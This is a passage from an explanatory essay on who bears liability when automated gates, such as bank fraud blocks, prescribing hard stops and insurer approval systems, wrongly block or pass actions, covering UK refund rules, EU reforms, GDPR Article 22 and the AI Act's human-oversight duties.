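Legislation that Parliament had passed two weeks earlier led to the refund rules of October 2024. The rules cap the required refund at £85,000 per claim, but Frontier Economics found that more than 99% of reimbursable claims fall below that. The exclusion of international payments matters more than the cap, and it means Mrs Philipp would still get nothing. Estimated losses from international scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and some of that rise may have come from criminals moving to payments that banks need not refund. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on changes to the rules and to publish its decision in May 2027.

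European Union law already protects customers when a thief moves their money without their consent. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a ruling of 15 October about a Polish woman who typed her login details into a fake bank website and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund, arguing that she had been grossly negligent. The court held that the bank must refund her first, normally by the end of the next business day, and can then try to recover the money from her if it can prove gross negligence.

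A proposed EU reform would extend refunds to some customers who authorise the payment themselves. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that banks would have 15 business days to repay customers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank, on certain conditions. This is much narrower than the British duty, which also covers fake sales and many investment scams. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the reform by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to PwC Legal (2026), so banks would probably have until late 2028 to comply.

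**Medicine.** A doctor cannot rely on the software's approval in the way that Barclays relied on its customer's. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether she acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have. The fact that the software raised no objection is part of the evidence, since competent doctors do use tested tools, but her duty to the patient continues after the software approves the order. Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors that they are responsible for any prescription they sign. In the United States, a pharmacist who fills a prescription for a controlled drug such as an opioid has a "corresponding responsibility" to make sure it is legitimate, but the doctor remains responsible too.

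The hospital can be negligent too, for example if it switched off a check it knew was preventing deaths. Software companies have often been harder to hold liable. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described contracts in which vendors of medical records software shifted liability to hospitals and clinicians, even for errors the vendor knew about. The reasoning was that a trained professional uses the software and ought to catch its mistakes before they affect the patient.

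American device law rests on a similar assumption. Since 2016, software that advises a health professional has not been regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must support or provide recommendations, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. The FDA's guidance leaves ordinary warnings about drug interactions and allergies unregulated. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

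A permission gate meets these conditions less well as it becomes stricter and harder to understand. A doctor cannot easily review the basis for a learned model's score, and a hard stop is an unusual kind of recommendation because she cannot reject it on her own. The law does not explicitly cover hard stops, so a company has some reason to ask the FDA before selling one.

When a medical device injures a patient, who pays depends partly on how the FDA reviewed the device. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the agency's most demanding form of approval blocks most state-law claims against a device's maker. Most medical software that the FDA reviews goes through a less demanding process, which generally leaves those claims open.

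**Products.** The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Each member state must write it into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria enacts the directive, an injured Austrian will generally have to rely on the older law, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties.

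The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, it does not cover lost money. A patient poisoned because a faulty gate let through a medication order could therefore claim from the gate's manufacturer, but a scam victim could not use the directive to recover lost money from the company that built the bank's fraud model.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. This wording fits a prescribing gate as well as it fits a smoke alarm that fails to sound in a fire.

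This probably does not make every false pass a defect, since no threshold catches everything. The court would weigh the failure alongside other circumstances, including how the company presented the product. A company that told hospitals its gate misses one dangerous slip in five has a better defence than one that told them an overdose was impossible, as the Therac-25's manufacturer did. The company cannot use its contract with the hospital to escape liability to the patient. If the model is too complex for the patient to prove what went wrong, the court can order the company to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that the product was defective.

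A missing gate can also be a defect. Carlos Osorio injured his hand on a cheap table saw in Massachusetts and argued that the maker should have fitted a device that stops the blade when it touches skin. The maker objected that the device would make the saw heavier and much more expensive, but a jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. Prescribing software without a methotrexate check would be harder to defend, because the check costs little and ISMP recommends it. If the vendor supplied the check and the hospital left it off, the patient's better claim is probably against the hospital.

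### How a refund duty changes the threshold

A refund duty gives a bank a reason to block too much, and under the British rules that bias could be large. Suppose a customer wants to send £2,000. If the payment is a scam, handling the complaint costs the sending bank £50, and under the British rules its half of the refund costs another £1,000. A false block costs the bank £10 in staff time and the customer £100 in trouble. The cost rule then gives these thresholds:

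| Costs that count | False pass | False block | Block above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sending bank's, with no refund duty | £50 | £10 | 17% |
| The sending bank's, with the refund duty | £1,050 | £10 | 0.9% |
| The sending bank's, if it also pays £100 for each false block | £1,050 | £110 | 9.5% |
| Everyone's | £2,050 | £110 | 5.1% |

Under the refund duty, the bank would stop a payment with only a 2% risk of being a scam, even though the customer and the banks would together lose less if it went through. Making the bank compensate customers for false blocks corrects most of this. The bank then blocks slightly too few payments, because it pays the whole cost of each false block but only half the cost of each fraud.

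The amounts are invented, and real banks also fear losing customers. Frontier Economics found that the extra obstacles since 2023 mostly affected riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, where extra checks are most reasonable. But its estimate that the policy's benefits exceed its costs by £17 million to £29 million a year leaves out the cost of blocking honest payments. If each false block cost £20, an extra 850,000 to 1.45 million of them a year would cancel that net benefit.

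### Who pays for a false block

In English law, a bank that blocks a customer's payment may be liable for the resulting loss unless its contract allows the block. After the police warned Barclays about the fraud, the bank refused to send a further £250,000 for Mrs Philipp. Its contract allowed it to decline payments that it reasonably thought were connected to fraud. Without that term, Leggatt wrote, she could potentially have sued the bank if the refusal had caused her a loss. She had argued unsuccessfully that the bank had a duty to block payments, as well as a right to.

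A bank that wants to investigate can also delay a payment under the Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024. The power covers payments within the UK in sterling, and it works in three steps:

1. By the end of the business day after it receives the order, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud.
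2. By the same deadline, it must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what information it needs.
3. It must decide by the end of the fourth business day after it received the order.

The regulations do not specify whether a model's score is enough to establish reasonable grounds. A score of 60% with recognisable reasons behind it is probably enough, but a score of 1%, which would trigger a hold in the invented example, probably isn't.

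The bank must cover any charges and interest that the customer owes because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* already imposed the same liability for payments that a bank makes late or fails to make. This liability would cover a late fee on a credit card, but not losses from a failed house purchase. To recover those losses, the customer would have to show that the bank broke its contract, which is difficult if its suspicion was reasonable.

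Most customers take such disputes to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which they can use for free. In its decision *DRN-5385511*, a man had tried to send £700 to a friend in November 2024. TSB's automated system flagged the payment and blocked his online banking. He gave few details, the story resembled a romance scam, and the bank called the police. The ombudsman found the block fair and thought £60 was enough compensation for long phone queues and a debit card blocked by mistake. But she ordered TSB to let him move his account elsewhere, because he no longer wanted to make the payment and the restrictions had lasted for months.

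Compensation for a blocked payment seems to depend on how the bank handles the block, not on whether the payment was honest. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5811182*, an investigator thought RBS's short restriction was reasonable and £40 was fair compensation for not calling the customer back. The service's *Blocks on payments mean that Tesh and Iona lost out* describes a couple who missed the deadline for an investment that then did very well, and who were compensated for distress and inconvenience but not for the lost gain. According to its *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*, the service usually considers a block for fraud checks reasonable, though it examines the bank's evidence and whether the block was proportionate.

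Each of these decisions makes sense on its own, because a bank that acted reasonably has done nothing wrong, but together they leave honest customers bearing the burden of a system that protects other people. The EU reform may make complaints easier. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* reports that all payment firms would have to take part in out-of-court dispute resolution if the consumer chose it.

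**Insurers.** In the United States, an insurer often has to approve a treatment before it will pay. The insurer controls only the payment, but a refusal still blocks a patient who cannot afford the treatment without it.

Courts have long expected doctors to contest such blocks. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a surgeon asked California's public health programme to approve eight more days in hospital for a patient after an operation on her leg. It approved four. The surgeon sent her home without asking again, and she later lost the leg. The appeal court held that the programme was not liable, but added that a doctor who complies "without protest" cannot escape responsibility for the patient, and that a payer could be liable if it unreasonably disregarded appeals.

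Many patients cannot recover damages from the insurer. Aetna declined to pay for the arthritis drug Juan Davila's doctor had prescribed until Davila tried a cheaper one, which he said caused severe bleeding. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that federal law on employee benefits barred his claim under Texas law. The federal law lets a patient recover the benefit the plan should have paid for but not damages for the injury, so an insurer that wrongly refuses to cover a $100 drug may owe only $100, even if the patient is badly harmed.

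Medicare, the federal programme for older Americans, began testing automated approval in January 2026. The pilot, called WISeR, was set to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money it saves when they stop unnecessary care. It adjusts the payment for quality, but the companies still have a reason to block too much care.

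Several states also require a clinician to make any decision to deny treatment. A California law in force since January 2025 reserves decisions about medical necessity for a doctor or another qualified professional. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. Under rules like these, software can approve a treatment on its own but cannot refuse one, which is the reverse of a veto-only gate.

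A law that requires a clinician's decision, but no minimum review time or record of the reasons, could still allow denials with almost no review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and those claims were for care that patients had already received. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and those plans cover roughly two-thirds of Americans with insurance through work.

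**Over-strict products.** A gate that blocks too much can also, in principle, be defective under the EU directive, because the definition of a defect covers injuries from a refusal as well as from a harmful action. Suppose a gate delays an urgent antibiotic for two hours and the patient suffers permanent damage. One mistaken block would be weak evidence of a defect, because any useful threshold produces some mistaken blocks. A stronger argument would be that people are entitled to expect an emergency override, which the designer could have added. If the designer included one and the hospital disabled it, the patient would have to sue the hospital.

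### When a score counts as a decision

Data protection law gives people a different remedy for a false block. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

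A company might try to avoid these rules by splitting the work with another. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave banks a score for how likely a person was to repay. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it described its scoring in broad terms but argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been unable to get a full explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank did not know how SCHUFA produced the score.

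The ruling matters for any gate that uses an outside company's model. If a bank blocks nearly every payment that a supplier's model rates as risky, the supplier may legally be the one making the decision. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

Whether a block is significant enough for Article 22 to apply depends on its effects. A declined £15 payment for lunch almost certainly isn't, while a blocked house deposit probably is. The GDPR's introductory text also mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which national law may authorise automated decisions. Article 22 gives little help to the victim of a false pass, because the system did what she asked.

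Adding a person to the process takes a decision outside the article only if that person has a real say in it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on the case of drivers whom Uber had locked out of its app over alleged fraud. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's role in those decisions was much more than symbolic. The same doubt might apply to a pharmacist who has 30 seconds for each prescription.

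These rules are loosening. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, but keeps the right to human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the decision.

### Who answers for an override

A British customer who ignores her bank's warning and sends money to a criminal will usually still get a refund. The bank can refuse if she was grossly negligent, but it cannot use that exception against a vulnerable customer. Banks have rejected only 3% of in-scope claims on this ground, though one firm rejected more than 25% and others rejected none. A soft stop, which the customer can dismiss, therefore gives the bank little legal protection and a reason to replace warnings with blocks.

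If a doctor overrides a correct warning and the patient is harmed, the log will be evidence that she knew about the risk. That alone does not make her negligent, since doctors rightly override many alerts. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical regulators, advised in 2024 that doctors should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's advice. A short note about the patient's kidney results, for example, would be much better evidence of the doctor's reasons than a menu choice such as "others".

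A pharmacist who lifts a hard stop usually shares the responsibility, because they have a separate duty to the patient. A doctor who clears the methotrexate block by entering a false cancer diagnosis has no pharmacist sharing responsibility for the override, and she has also falsified a medical record.

The manufacturer is not liable if its gate correctly blocked the order and the doctor made an informed choice to override it. It may be liable if the reason given for the block was wrong or misleading. Under the EU directive, a patient injured partly by a defective product can claim full compensation from its manufacturer, even if the doctor's mistake contributed to the injury. The manufacturer may then seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital under national law.

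### Human oversight when the machine checks the human

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must give them training, authority and support. These requirements do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices.

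Many gates will fall outside the duty even then. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud, so a bank's payment gate would not normally qualify. A system that helps a public authority decide who receives healthcare would probably qualify.

Where the duty does apply, it assumes that a machine produces an answer and a person checks it, but in a permission gate the person acts first. If the overseer is the doctor who submitted the order, her power to reverse the output lets her ignore the gate, so every hard stop becomes a soft one. Oversight by a pharmacist makes more sense for blocks, which the pharmacist can review and lift, but it would catch few false passes, because a passed order gives the pharmacist no reason to look. To find those, someone would have to examine a sample of passed orders, which is closer to auditing than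 to overseeing individual decisions.

The power to stop the system is also awkward to apply to a gate. Stopping an AI that acts by itself usually makes things safer, but a stopped gate either lets every action through unchecked (fails open) or blocks them all (fails closed). The designer has to choose between these before anyone can use the stop button safely.

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued more broadly that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. As a result, he said, the policies make a flawed system look safe and let officials and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch its errors, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its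 representatives approve it.

The AI Act is less open to this criticism than many of the policies Green reviewed, because it also places duties on the companies that build and use the system. His demand for evidence is still more useful for a gate. If a hospital plants errors to test its pharmacists and they catch almost none, it should not count them as a safeguard. Removing the human altogether would be a mistake, since someone has to override the gate when it wrongly blocks an action.

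### Proposals to move the duties

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue the companies behind AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. Unlike the product rules, the directive could have helped people who had lost only money. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

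Some lawmakers want to try again. In Jahangir's (2026) interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system. In late October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parliament's centrist groups disagreed about reviving such rules.

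A bill that US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025 would move responsibility the other way. It would protect AI developers from many lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their product, provided the developers publish information about how it works and where it fails. That information would be valuable to hospitals, but the bill depends on the professional being able to act on it, which is doubtful for a doctor whose hospital chose the gate, set its threshold and gave her no time to check its work.

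Other scholars have suggested a fund that would compensate injured patients without requiring proof of fault, as the United States does for some vaccine injuries. Patients would be paid sooner, but the companies and hospitals would have less reason to reduce errors unless their contributions to the fund rose with the harm they caused.

A more practical way to divide the duties is an older rule from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a gate, this gives much the same division as moral responsibility. The developer answers for testing, the hospital or bank for the threshold and the override, and the doctor for what she knew about the patient. Current law already holds the doctor liable for her share, and the EU directive makes the developer liable for more of its own. The largest remaining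 gap is the liability of the organisation that runs the gate, which in most of these cases pays very little when the gate stops someone who should have gone ahead.
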